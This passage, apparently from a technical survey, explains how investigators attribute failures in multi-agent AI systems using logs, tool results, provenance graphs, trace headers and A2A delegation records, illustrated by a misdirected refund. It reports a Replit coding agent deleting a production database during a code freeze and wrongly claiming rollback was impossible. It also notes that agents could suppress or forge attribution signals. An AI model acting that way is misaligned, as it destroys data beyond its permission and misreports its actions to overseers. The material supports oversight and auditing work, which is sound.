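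Inferred reasoning is weaker evidence than recorded reasoning because the agent never used it. Recorded reasoning, even if it left things out, was part of the text the agent used to produce its answer. Watson infers reasoning with a second copy of the agent, which in the main method is given the answer it has to reach. Rombaut and colleagues acknowledge that even identical settings don't guarantee identical outputs, so the copy may not behave as the original did.

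Several incompatible explanations can also pass Watson's checks. The lookup agent might have picked the stale reference because it came first in the list or because it had a "verified" label. Both explanations emphasize the same memory entry, so both could easily pass a check on which parts of the prompt mattered. The merged summary would then favour whichever explanation the copy produced more often.

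The hiding test is more informative than the reasoning it checks because it is an experiment on the model itself. In run B, where the orchestrator took the stale reference from an old order, hiding that order should change the payment instruction and reveal the source. But the test can fail when the same reference appears twice. If the lookup agent's reply also contained the stale reference, hiding only one copy would barely change the payment instruction, so both sources would look unimportant. An investigator would have to hide both together to see that they mattered, and even then wouldn't know which one the orchestrator had used.

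Both the hiding test and the reconstruction start from the agent's exact prompt, so neither can make up for a log that omits it.

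## What is lost without tool results and outside effects

A log can hold every prompt and reply in the refund run and still not show where the money went, because the transfer takes place in a banking system that none of the models can see. Logs often have a single entry for a tool call, which merges four events:

| Event | In the refund run | How it can differ from the event before it |
|---|---|---|
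| Requested call | The payment agent's model asks for a transfer of 420 euros to an account | – |
| Executed call | The harness sends the transfer to the bank | The harness changes, repeats or refuses the call |
| Returned result | The model receives "success" | The tool reports wrongly, or the harness shortens the report |
| Effect | 420 euros reach another customer's account | The effect is late, partial or missing |

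*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) traces a Model Context Protocol call from the model to the host (the application containing the harness), on to the tool's server and back. The tool's outside effect produces no separate message. According to *MCPShield* (2026), the client receives only the result by default, and the details of what the tool did stay on the server unless someone has set up auditing. The payment firm could probably audit its own transfer tool, but the retailer couldn't.

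### One request, two transfers

Suppose the bank carries out the transfer, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The harness treats the call as failed and sends it again. The model has requested one transfer and receives one "success", but the harness has executed two, and the wrong customer now has 840 euros.

A log of executed calls would show both attempts to transfer 420 euros, but a log of the model's text would show only one, giving an investigator no reason to suspect the harness. Payment systems often prevent such duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that marks the second request as a repeat of the first. If the harness logs the key with each attempt, an investigator can see whether the harness reused the key or wrongly created a new one.

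Measuring each stage of a call separately can help find this kind of fault. In their survey of agent logging, Wang and colleagues describe ProMCP, a profiler that Anjum, Zheng and colleagues published in 2026. It places recording code at several points in the host, client and server, and measures tokens and latency across those stages. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) explains that counting calls understates their overhead, because each call also involves adding the tool's schema to the prompt, transporting the call and adding the result to the context.

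In the double transfer, measurements on the server could show two executions when the model had requested only one. They would not help with the original refund run, because a correct refund and a misdirected one could produce the same token counts and nearly the same timings if the right and wrong account numbers have the same length.

### What "success" means

The "success" at step 7 means only that the transfer went through. The tool had no information about which customer the orchestrator was supposed to pay, so it could not detect that the refund had gone to the wrong one.

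Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. The orchestrator closes the case because the tool returned "success", but that result supports only the claim that money moved. A checker that read only the result would have passed the run. To find the mistake at step 8, the checker has to compare the name on the receiving account, which the bank holds, with the name on the order, which the retailer holds.

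### Hard cases

#### A shortened result

Suppose the bank's full reply was "success" followed by a warning that the account holder's name didn't match the customer's, but the harness kept only the first field to save tokens. The payment agent's model would never have received the warning.

The payment firm needs to log both the bank's full reply and the model's input to see that the harness removed the warning. An investigator who has only the reply will wrongly conclude that the model ignored the warning, and one who has only the input will wrongly conclude that the bank gave none. The firm could avoid storing most results twice by keeping the full reply and the exact version of the code that shortened it, provided that this code always gives the same output for the same input.

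Software that shortens tool results is common enough to have its own research literature. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, list compressors for command output among the layers that developers add to coding agents, and note that people usually evaluate these layers by how much text they remove. Deleting a warning about the account holder would therefore improve a compressor's score.

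#### A result that was already wrong

Now suppose the lookup agent had returned the right reference, but the payment firm's own table of references and accounts was out of date. Every agent did its job properly, but the payment agent asked for the right customer's account and got somebody else's.

Without the table's reply, the log shows the right reference going into the payment agent and a transfer to the wrong account coming out. That looks like a mistake by the model. The stored reply separates three explanations, each with a different repair:

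| What the table returned | Account in the agent's transfer call | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The right account | A wrong account | The agent misread the result |
| An error or nothing | A wrong account | The agent invented a result |
| A wrong account | The same wrong account | The table or the software that reads it |

If the log omits the middle step and the three explanations are equally common, no method that uses only the log can identify the right one more than a third of the time. Querying the table again cannot reliably replace the missing record. If someone has corrected the table since, the investigator would wrongly blame the model.

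Even the stored reply doesn't show whether the table's contents were wrong or the software read the wrong row. The payment firm would need the table's history to find out.

#### An effect that appears hours later

Some tools report "success" when they accept a request, before they have carried it out. For example, a bank might queue a transfer at 4 p.m. and reject it at 9 p.m. because the account has closed. By then the agent's run has ended, and its trace shows a completed payment.

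The payment firm can connect the rejection to the run if the tool's result included a transfer number and the firm stored it. Without that number, it has to match them by amount and time. If its agents sent three transfers of 420 euros that afternoon, all to accounts at the same bank, the rejection notice may fit any of them. It would also help the firm to log "accepted" and "completed" as separate events, so that a transfer without a "completed" event is treated as having an unknown outcome.

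#### Two agents changing the same record

The stale reference could have come from a collision between two agents. Suppose one agent updates payment references and another updates phone numbers, and both read version 7 of the customer's record. The first agent writes the new payment reference. The second agent then writes back the whole record with a new phone number and the old reference, overwriting the first agent's change, and both writes return "success".

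Neither agent's trace contains an error, and the second agent's trace has no record of a change to the payment reference. An investigator can find the collision only by learning which version each agent read and which version each write replaced. Timestamps may not show which write came first, because the agents may run on machines whose clocks differ by more than the time between the writes. The database's change log is better evidence if the database numbers its writes in the order it applies them.

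The database could also refuse any write based on an outdated version. The second agent would then receive an error, which an ordinary trace would record. As things stand, the stale reference causes no trouble until the refund run, perhaps months later, so the fault originates in a run that the refund trace doesn't include.

### How often tools are involved in failures

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure errors of this kind. It collects 148 traces of agents answering research questions or repairing software, in which four annotators marked 841 errors. The error categories distinguish invented tool outputs, misread tool outputs, and failures of outside services, such as rate limits and missing resources.

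The models of the time had great difficulty finding the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at identifying both the type and location of errors, scoring 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the software traces. Much of the difficulty came from the traces' length. The research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens by OpenAI's count, more than some of the models could process, and scores were lower on longer traces. These results are now mainly of historical interest, though the much newer models that Zhu and Pu tested also struggled with natural failures.

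Barke and colleagues studied which errors cause agent runs to fail. They gathered 170 failed runs, marked every failure in each, and identified the first one from which the agent didn't recover. The work took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes per run. The traces included tool calls, tool outputs and any observable state of the environment.

Misreading a tool's output was the most common critical failure, occurring in about 52 of the 170 runs (31%). An outside system's failure was critical in about 8 runs and a malformed tool call in 1. These counts are converted from the paper's percentages. A company that checks whether its agents' calls are well formed but doesn't store what the tools return would miss nearly all the tool-related failures in this collection.

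Deshpande and colleagues suggested that agents recover more easily from misread outputs than from failures of outside services. That may still be true, because misreadings can cause more failed runs if they are much more frequent, even though agents recover from most of them. Barke and colleagues examined only failed runs, so their figures don't measure how often agents recover. Apart from a set of cloud-incident runs, their data came from research systems and benchmarks, and the proportions could be quite different in a company that handles refunds.

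#### Errors that only a stored result reveals

In one of the retail runs, an agent requested a product's details and told the customer that there were 11 T-shirt options. The stored tool response contained a different number of available options, so an investigator could see that the agent had miscounted. Without that response, the investigator couldn't have known whether the agent had miscounted or had correctly counted a faulty product list.

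Barke and colleagues automated this kind of comparison in a system called AgentRx. A language model reads the tools' descriptions, any company policy and the run so far, and writes checks that each step should pass. For the T-shirt run, it wrote a check that counted the options in the tool response again. Software or a second model call then applies the checks, and a judge model receives the list of violations along with the trace. The judge can disregard a violation if the rest of the run suggests it doesn't matter.

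The next table shows how often GPT-5, acting as the judge, named the critical step.

| Runs | Failures | Misread output was critical | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 20.5% | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents | 42 | 33.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 34.1% | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 33.3% | 51.9% | 61.5% |

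The last column somewhat overstates how well the checks work, because it uses the best of several versions for each set of runs. For cloud incidents, the best version used no checks, only a list of questions about types of failure. Those runs also had a median of three steps, which makes the right step much easier to guess.

The evidence for the checks is strongest for misread outputs. In the retail runs, the judge with the list of questions labelled 66.7% of these failures correctly, and adding the checks raised this to 100%. But only eight retail runs failed this way, and the judge made three attempts at each. For system failures, the checks raised accuracy from 0% to 66.7%, but this is based on a single run, which the judge labelled correctly in two of three attempts.

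Both versions of the judge could read the tool outputs, so the experiment measures the benefit of checking stored results, not the damage from losing them. It does show that storing a result doesn't guarantee that an automated reader will use it well. In one cloud-incident run, a database query failed because of a problem with the service's endpoint. Most of the checks concerned whether the agent had used the right query and cluster, and they steered the judge away from the real cause.

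### When an agent's account contradicts the outside system

In one of the web and file runs, the orchestrator assumed that a PDF had downloaded when it hadn't, and based its plan on the missing file. Human annotators identified this false assumption as the critical failure. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run at step 51, long after the plan had gone wrong. An investigator who trusted the orchestrator's messages would have believed that the file was there. A record of the download's result or the folder's contents would have shown that it was missing.

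In a better-known case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live application's production database during a freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. By Lemkin's account, the agent wrote that it had deleted the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

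The agent's messages were therefore right about one outside fact and wrong about another, and their wording gave no reliable way to tell which claim was true. The successful restoration showed that the second claim was false. If Lemkin had relied on the conversation alone, a recoverable loss might have become permanent, and an investigator would have overstated the damage the agent caused.

For the same reason, an agent's closing summary is poor evidence of an effect. A returned result is better evidence because it comes from the tool, though it can still be wrong or premature. The best evidence usually comes from the system where the change was supposed to happen. Operating-system probes can provide some of this evidence, but only on a company's own machines.

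### Are tool results indispensable?

Zhu and Pu's test supports the claim that tool results add little when the agent's decision is at fault and the log already contains both the decision and the outcome. The models still found the origins of most faults without the tool and state fields. But those faults were wrongly chosen references, and the models could still see the effect in the verifier's expected and actual values, so the test doesn't show that tool results are unnecessary in general.

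When a tool or its data causes a failure, the returned result is often the only evidence of this in the agent's own records. The tool's operator may have better evidence, but the agent's owner would have to ask for it. Nobody knows before a failure whether a tool will cause it, so an owner who leaves out tool results because they usually don't matter risks lacking that evidence when a tool is at fault.

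A company can log some tool results by reference instead of storing them in full. If an agent reads a fixed version of a document, the log needs only the document's identifier and version, as long as the company keeps that version and the agent received all of it. Balances, search results and memory lookups change over time, so the log should contain what the tool returned each time.

When a call changes an outside system, the evidence must also include a separate reading of that system after the change. The reading should come from a different source where possible. In the variant with the outdated account table, checking the same table for the account's owner would probably repeat the error, but the bank could supply the account holder's name from its own records.

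## Provenance of messages and the data behind them

A complete log of the refund run contains the stale reference in at least four places: the memory entry, the lookup agent's reply, the payment instruction and the payment agent's search for an account. A list of these events shows only when each copy appeared, while a provenance record also shows which earlier copy it came from. Without provenance fields, every model Zhu and Pu tested became worse at finding the origin of a failure.

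### The W3C PROV model

The standard vocabulary for such records comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium. It has three basic types:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or a memory entry.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A model call is an activity.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, a company or running software, so the term covers more than AI agents.

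PROV has seven core relations between entities, activities and agents. Usage links an activity to an entity it consumed, and generation links an entity to the activity that produced it. Communication links two activities when one used an entity the other produced, and derivation links an entity to the earlier entity it came from. The other three relations concern responsibility. Attribution links an entity to an agent, association links an activity to an agent, and delegation links an agent to the agent it acts for. Attribution in PROV is much narrower than failure attribution because it does not identify what went wrong.

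Suppose one of the retailer's programs copied the stale reference into memory from an old order. The refund run then gives this graph, with one entity per row:

| Entity | Activity that generated it | Agent | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | A write to memory, months earlier | The retailer's import program | An old order |
| Lookup agent's reply | Memory lookup (steps 3–4) | Lookup agent | The memory entry |
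| Payment instruction | Model call (step 5) | Orchestrator | The lookup agent's reply (reference) and the customer's request (amount) |
| Account number | Account search (step 6) | Payment firm's agent | The payment instruction and the firm's account table |
| Transfer | Tool call (step 6) | Payment firm's agent | The account number (recipient) and the payment instruction (amount) |

An investigator can start at the transfer and follow the last column back through the account number, the instruction, the reply and the memory entry to the old order. In run B, where the orchestrator took the reference from an old order in its own context, the instruction's row would list that order and the path would bypass the lookup agent. Once the retailer knows that the memory entry is stale, it can also follow the links forwards to find every other payment derived from it.

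The last column is the hardest to fill in. W3C points out that an artist may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, so the painting isn't derived from everything the artist used. In run B, the orchestrator's model call used both the lookup agent's reply and the old order, but the reference came from only one of them. PROV can record which one, but by design it doesn't specify how to find out.

### Influence and support

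Wang and colleagues' survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* adapts PROV to AI agents. It describes a run's execution provenance as a graph in which each node is either an item with content, such as a message, or an event, such as a tool call. Each link has one of nine types, and the last column of the table shows how an investigator can obtain each type. Software records some links during the run, while a person or program has to infer others afterwards. An agent can also declare a link, for example by citing a source.

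| Relation | Example from the refund run | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Use: a step received an item | The orchestrator's model received the lookup agent's reply | Recorded |
| Generate: a step produced an item | The model call produced the payment instruction | Recorded |
| Update: a new version replaced an old one in the same place | Someone corrects the memory entry | Recorded if the store numbers its versions, otherwise inferred |
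| Trigger: something caused a step to happen at all | The refund request led to the lookup | Recorded if the harness starts the step automatically, otherwise inferred |
| Depend on: a step would have gone differently without something | With the right reference in the reply, the orchestrator would have sent a different instruction | Inferred |
| Derive: one item's content is a transformation of another's | The instruction repeats the reference from the reply | Inferred or declared |
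| Support: an item's content justifies a claim or step | A current order with the same reference would justify the payment | Inferred or declared |
| Contradict: two items cannot both be true | Memory and the payment firm's table give the reference different owners | Inferred or declared |
| Invalidate: new evidence makes an item unusable | After the checker's finding, no agent should rely on the memory entry | Inferred or declared |

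Anyone can check a recorded link against the log, but an inferred link is a judgement, no matter how detailed the log is. Wang and colleagues therefore advise companies that need auditable agents to log whole steps and spend the rest of the budget on ways to replay them and on careful annotation. They also treat any claim that a particular agent was responsible as inferred, because responsibility depends on what would have happened otherwise.

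Like the "success" at step 7, a memory entry can influence a decision without supporting it. If the entry held a reference but no customer's name, it could still have determined who got the money, but a third party reading it would have no reason to think the reference belonged to this customer. The graph would then have a "depend on" link without a "support" link, which suggests that the agent should have looked for better evidence.

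The actual stale entry is harder to classify. The survey's introduction gives a false memory as an example of something that can cause an action "while supporting nothing". But its formal test for support takes an item's content as given, and the stale entry records the reference as belonging to the customer, so by that test the entry did support the payment. The fault was that the entry was false, which the graph can show only through "contradict" and "invalidate" links that someone adds later.

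Wang and colleagues also rated 25 benchmark entries on what they cover. None evaluates the whole chain, from evidence and tool outputs, through memory updates and answers, to outside effects and repairs. A benchmark of provenance needs labelled links and runs that others can replay, so adding more tasks of the current kind wouldn't fill the gap. Even with those, there may be no single correct graph to score against, since annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a passage that the model received but didn't need counts as a dependency. No independent second rater scored the entries, and the survey's collection of 71 works is not exhaustive.

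### PROV-AGENT

Agent frameworks often store prompts and replies separately from records of the data processing around them. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) joins the two by extending PROV with types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and replies. A decorator on each tool records its inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the model records the prompt, the reply and settings such as temperature. The software then links each tool execution to the model calls it relied on.

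They applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a simulation uses sensor data to predict the effects of different settings, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses between them. Each choice feeds into the next, so a mistake can spread through a print with thousands of layers. An engineer can use the graph to trace a bad layer back to an earlier decision and the prompt, scores and sensor readings behind it. The evaluation was preliminary. It demonstrated such queries before the live link between the sensors and the simulation was finished, and it did not measure how often they find the right cause, which would be stronger evidence.

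Souza and colleagues link each reply to the prompt as a whole, so in run B their graph wouldn't show which item in the prompt supplied the reference.

### How memory entries keep their history

Tracing the transfer back to the old order depends on a memory entry that may be months old. The trace stops there if the entry contains only a customer's name and a reference. According to Wang and colleagues, each write to memory should also record the source, the time, the agent that wrote it, any change made to the content (such as a summary) and its update history. Each read should record the query, the entries returned and whether they were still valid.

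A PROV entity has fixed aspects, so a corrected memory entry is a new entity. The record should keep the old entity and mark it invalid, so that an investigator can still see what the lookup agent received.

Existing memory systems mostly lack these features. Wang and colleagues rated seven, including MemGPT and Mem0, and found that all had at least partial support for tracing writes and reads, but none had full support for handling conflicts, detecting stale entries or checking entries against evidence. Some outside security tools track conflicts better, but they recover only how the current run used an entry, not the entry's earlier history. In the refund run, such a tool might connect the payment to the memory entry without showing the investigator who wrote the entry.

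### Labels on untrusted data

Another way to track data is to attach a label to it when it enters a system and copy the label to everything produced from the data. Security engineers call this information-flow control and use it to keep secrets from leaking and untrusted text from controlling sensitive actions.

Suppose the retailer labels a memory entry "unconfirmed" when nobody has checked it for 90 days. The lookup agent's reply would inherit the label from the stale entry, and the payment instruction would inherit it from the reply. The harness could then hold the payment until someone confirmed the reference. The label in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) also includes a confidence score between 0 and 1 and identifies the event the data came from, so an investigator could trace the data back to a particular memory read.

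Data can affect an action without appearing in it. If the orchestrator pays because an unconfirmed entry lists the customer as eligible, the payment instruction may contain nothing from that entry. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between requests, handles this by giving each step the labels of both its inputs and the decisions that led to it.

The main difficulty is deciding which labels a model's output should get. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a reply inherits the labels of every message and tool description in the prompt. The paper says this rule is "sound but may be overly conservative". Under it, one unconfirmed entry in the orchestrator's context would mark everything the orchestrator wrote afterwards as unconfirmed, even unrelated instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that eventually every piece of data carries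 every label, and the labels become useless.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how far a system's design can prevent this. They simulated five agents sharing tasks of 20 tool calls, without using a language model. Each agent permanently kept every label it encountered. With four sensitive calls per task, the share of calls affected by a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central orchestrator, as it does at the retailer, than when agents were connected directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped, but no arrangement stopped the labels from spreading.

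### Whether everything depends on everything

Labels spread this way because a model reads its whole context at once, and any part of the context may affect any part of the output. This is also the main objection to provenance graphs. If every step in a 50-step run depends on all the steps before it, the graph has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 links, and tracing back from a failure only gives the investigator a list of every earlier step, which the order of events already showed.

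The objection is correct that harness logs alone can't rule out these links, but a model may receive ten items and depend on only one. The graph also has far fewer links when the question is about an exact value, because the orchestrator could only have copied the stale reference from an item that contains it. Bad plans and misleading summaries are harder to trace because their influence may leave no matching text.

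One way to reduce the number of links in the graph is to make the orchestrator declare which message it took the reference from. This adds little overhead, and the harness can check that the reference appears in that message. But if two messages contain the reference, the check will pass whichever one the orchestrator names. In a stricter design, the orchestrator would name a stored value and the harness would insert it into the instruction. Because the harness would do the copying, it could record the link with certainty. This works for references and amounts but not for summaries, which the model has to write.

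Investigators can also hide one item in the prompt at a time and see whether the output changes, much as Watson does. Testing all 1,225 links ten times each, to allow for randomness, would take 12,250 re-runs. Testing only the links between the payment instruction and a dozen items in its prompt would take 120. Like Watson's test, this one can miss an item's influence when another item contains the same reference.

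*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that applies a similar idea while the agent is running. The method identifies the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those messages alone. Because the model doesn't receive the other messages this time, they can affect the new reply only through the choice of which messages to keep. This requires extra computation for each reply. The method also has to be in place before the failure, since regenerating a reply afterwards doesn't reveal what the original depended on.

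Another option is to link whole messages instead of individual values. The resulting graph is far smaller, but it can't show whether the payment instruction took its amount or its reference from a given message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. This could mislead in the refund run, because a payment reference is only a few characters long, so its source might score low even though the reference determined who got the money.

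### BLADE

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses coarse, inferred links to decide which parts of a failed run to examine more closely. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. A dependency graph shows that the answer came from the program's output, but not that an agent misread that output.

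BLADE works in three stages, all using Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options:

1. For each step, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps links with a probability of at least 0.3.
2. BLADE picks up to two likely sources for each step, and Jev judges how the step used them. The possible findings include faithful use, misinterpretation, acceptance without checking, and passing on an existing error.
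3. Jev reads the whole run together with the links and findings and names the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one with no findings.

The first stage avoids a dense graph partly because its question requires the probabilities for "depends on" to add up to 1. No step can therefore have more than three such links above 0.3, however many sources it used.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs, 1,044 of which had injected errors. The table shows how often Jev named the correct step.

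| Runs | Type of failure | Run alone | With links | With links and audits (BLADE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built systems | Natural | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, generated systems | Natural | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Injected | 78.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN | Injected | 52.6% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT | Injected | 54.3% | – | 65.4% |

Links alone made little difference, and on Magentic-One accuracy fell slightly. Adding the audits raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points over links alone on the four sets where Guo and colleagues tested this. When they randomly reassigned the links and findings to other pairs of steps, accuracy fell below that of the full method on all four, so the content of the evidence seems to matter. Auditing every possible pair was no better than BLADE on three of the sets, though BLADE examined only 13% to 23% as many pairs.

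The evidence is weaker for natural failures. On the 58 runs from hand-built systems, BLADE beat reading the run alone by four runs, and a simple binary search did as well as BLADE. When an audit found that an agent had misused a source, that step was decisive 59.5% of the time on Magentic-One but only 11.9% on Who&When. A company that assumed each misuse had caused the failure would therefore usually blame the wrong step on Who&When.

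BLADE also depends on what the log contains. It shortened 22 runs to fit Jev's limit of 32,000 tokens, which may have removed useful evidence. Guo and colleagues tested BLADE only with Jev as the decision model. BLADE would probably be more useful in run B, where the orchestrator ignored a correct reply, than in the original refund run, where each agent accurately passed on a reference that was already stale. To catch that error, Jev would have to judge that the lookup agent should have checked the entry, which would be difficult if the log didn't include the entry's age.

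### When only the final text survives

Sometimes no log is available, for example when someone pastes a report by several agents into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides each agent's identity in the text it writes. Each agent has a secret key that makes its model slightly more likely to choose certain tokens. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window of 64 tokens along the text, scores each window against each key, and looks for the points where the best-matching agent changes.

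They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on conversations between four, five or six agents in three arrangements. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The best alternative in each setting, an adapted watermarking method, scored 78.6% to 84.2%. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which could use only the wording, scored below 33%.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts and tried to attribute the failures. A method that reads the whole transcript at once found the responsible agent 54.3% of the time with the original names and 4.2% without them, as expected when the transcript no longer identifies anyone. Using names recovered from the hidden signals raised this to 24.5%, but accuracy in finding the responsible step rose only from 9.7% to 10.7%.

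Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by 5.3% in relative terms, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6%. In both tests the auditor knew the true boundaries between agents, so the losses could be larger in practice. The method also requires every agent to cooperate and to control how its model picks tokens, and customers of hosted models usually lack that control. Nian and colleagues did not test it against agents that suppress or forge the signal, so signed messages would be better evidence in a dispute between companies.

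The hidden signal shows who wrote a passage but not where its content came from. The orchestrator wrote the payment instruction in both run A and run B, so the instruction would carry the orchestrator's signal whether the stale reference came from the lookup agent or from an old order.

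## What is lost when messages cross between organizations

The payment instruction leaves the retailer's systems at step 5 of the refund run. The retailer records which customer it meant to pay and which reference it sent. The payment firm records the account it found for that reference at step 6. Neither record alone shows where the failure began.

Call the customer Ana, the person who received the money Ben, and the reference R. Two different runs could leave the same entries at both companies:

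| What happened | Retailer's log | Payment firm's log | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| R belongs to Ben, and the retailer's memory is out of date | Refund for Ana, reference R, "success" | Reference R, Ben's account | Step 3, at the retailer |
| R belongs to Ana, and the payment firm's table is out of date | Refund for Ana, reference R, "success" | Reference R, Ben's account | Step 6, at the payment firm |

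The retailer doesn't know that R led to Ben's account, and the payment firm doesn't know that the money was for Ana. An investigator can find the mismatch by comparing the two logs, but still needs the history of who held R to choose between the rows. If the payment firm issues the references, it probably has that history.

Some of this loss is easy to avoid. If the retailer had put Ana's name in the instruction, the payment firm's own log would have contained the mismatch, and its agent could have stopped the payment.

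### Joining traces with a shared header

To compare the logs, an investigator first has to find the entries about the same payment. Matching them by reference, amount and time often works, but it can fail if the retailer sends the same instruction twice. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) offers a more reliable method. It defines two HTTP headers, which are lines of metadata sent with a web request. The main one, `traceparent`, looks like this:

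`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The format of the header |
| Trace identifier | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The whole run, across all companies |
| Parent identifier | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The caller's current span |
| Flags | `01` | Whether the caller may have recorded the trace (the "sampled" flag) |

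The second header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries, where different tracing products can store their own identifiers. W3C forbids personal information in both headers, so the payment firm can't learn from them that the money was for Ana.

In the refund run, the retailer's harness would send the header with the payment instruction and put the identifier of its payment span (a8) in the parent field. The payment firm's tracing code would keep the trace identifier and open a new span with a8 as its parent. When the firm's agent called the bank, the code would send the same trace identifier with the firm's current span as the parent. If the bank did the same, the spans at all three companies would form one tree.

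The header carries only identifiers, though. Each company's spans stay in its own storage, so nobody can see the whole tree until someone combines them.

#### Where the link breaks

The payment firm may start a new trace instead of continuing the retailer's. W3C allows this for privacy, because a shared identifier lets a receiver work out that several requests belong to one transaction. Security is another reason, since a hostile caller could reuse identifiers to make the firm's monitoring data useless, or mark every request as sampled to run up its tracing bill. W3C regards the privacy risk as mostly theoretical and asks companies to restart traces as rarely as possible. A firm that does restart could store the incoming identifier as an attribute on its first span, which would preserve the connection without letting the caller control the firm's tracing.

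Software between the companies may also drop the header. W3C requires tracing tools to pass it on, but an old proxy or message queue may not follow the standard. The standard covers only HTTP, and other protocols need their own versions. If the retailer sent the instruction by email, it would not carry the header.

Even if the header arrives intact, the payment firm may keep its spans private. The retailer's trace then ends at a8, just as it would if the payment firm had recorded nothing. The sampled flag doesn't guarantee a recording, because a receiver that is overloaded or doesn't trust the caller may ignore the flag.

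Different versions of the header should cause fewer problems, because the first version of the standard already specifies that receivers read the fields they recognize in a newer header. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists a second version among the work still to deliver.

### What A2A carries

Agents at different companies also need a common way to exchange tasks. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs, is an open standard for this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardizes four things:

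- An agent card describes an agent's identity and skills, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. It also has a context identifier, which groups related tasks.
- A message contains text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.
- An artifact is something the task produced.

By design, the protocol leaves out an agent's tools, memory, model and plans. The A2A specification calls this principle "opaque execution", and it lets companies work together without revealing how their agents work. In the refund run, the retailer would receive a completed task and the word "success", but no record of the account lookup at step 6 or the call to the transfer tool.

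A2A can still help investigators match records. Its older documentation recommends that clients and servers pass on W3C's headers. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) advises developers to label their spans with the task and context identifiers, because otherwise each layer of software produces separate traces. Both companies know the task identifier, so it could link their records even if the payment firm starts a new trace.

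Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that lets the receiving agent return a list of its steps, each of which is a call to a tool or to another agent. If that other agent also supports the extension, its steps can appear inside the receiving agent's list. The retailer could then find out that the payment agent had looked up R and received Ben's account. But the payment firm's agent would be reporting on itself, and the firm would have to agree to reveal steps that A2A normally hides.

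#### Identity at each hop

Suppose the payment firm's agent delegates the transfer to an agent at the bank. The bank's agent can authenticate the payment firm, but the A2A messages don't show that a retailer requested the transfer or that Ana's request started the process. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in version 1.0.0 of the specification, which Ghumare's September 2026 guide also describes. Companies establish identity separately for each connection, and the messages don't carry the original user's identity down the chain.

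An investigator at the bank would therefore have to ask the payment firm who sent the request, then ask the retailer the same question. If either company had deleted its log, the investigator could not trace the request any further. The payment firm could write "on behalf of the retailer" in its message, but the bank would have only the firm's word for it.

Signed agent cards don't solve this problem. Ghumare explains that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the recipient must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. The signature also doesn't identify who delegated a particular task.

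The gap is particularly awkward when an agent needs permission partway through a task. Version 1.0 lets the bank's agent pause and ask for authorization, and the payment firm's agent can pass the request up to the retailer. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the request doesn't identify the agent that first made it. The retailer might think the payment firm needed approval when the request had come from the bank.

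AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) says the protocol also does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The protocol does set some limits. Ghumare notes that the pause itself authorizes nothing, and that agents must not assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. The retailer should log the exact amount, recipient and expiry date that a manager approved, because an entry that reads only "authorized" would not show an investigator what the permission covered.

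Lotfi and colleagues recommend a signed token that carries the originator's identity and the whole chain of delegation. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

### Why traces and delegations differ

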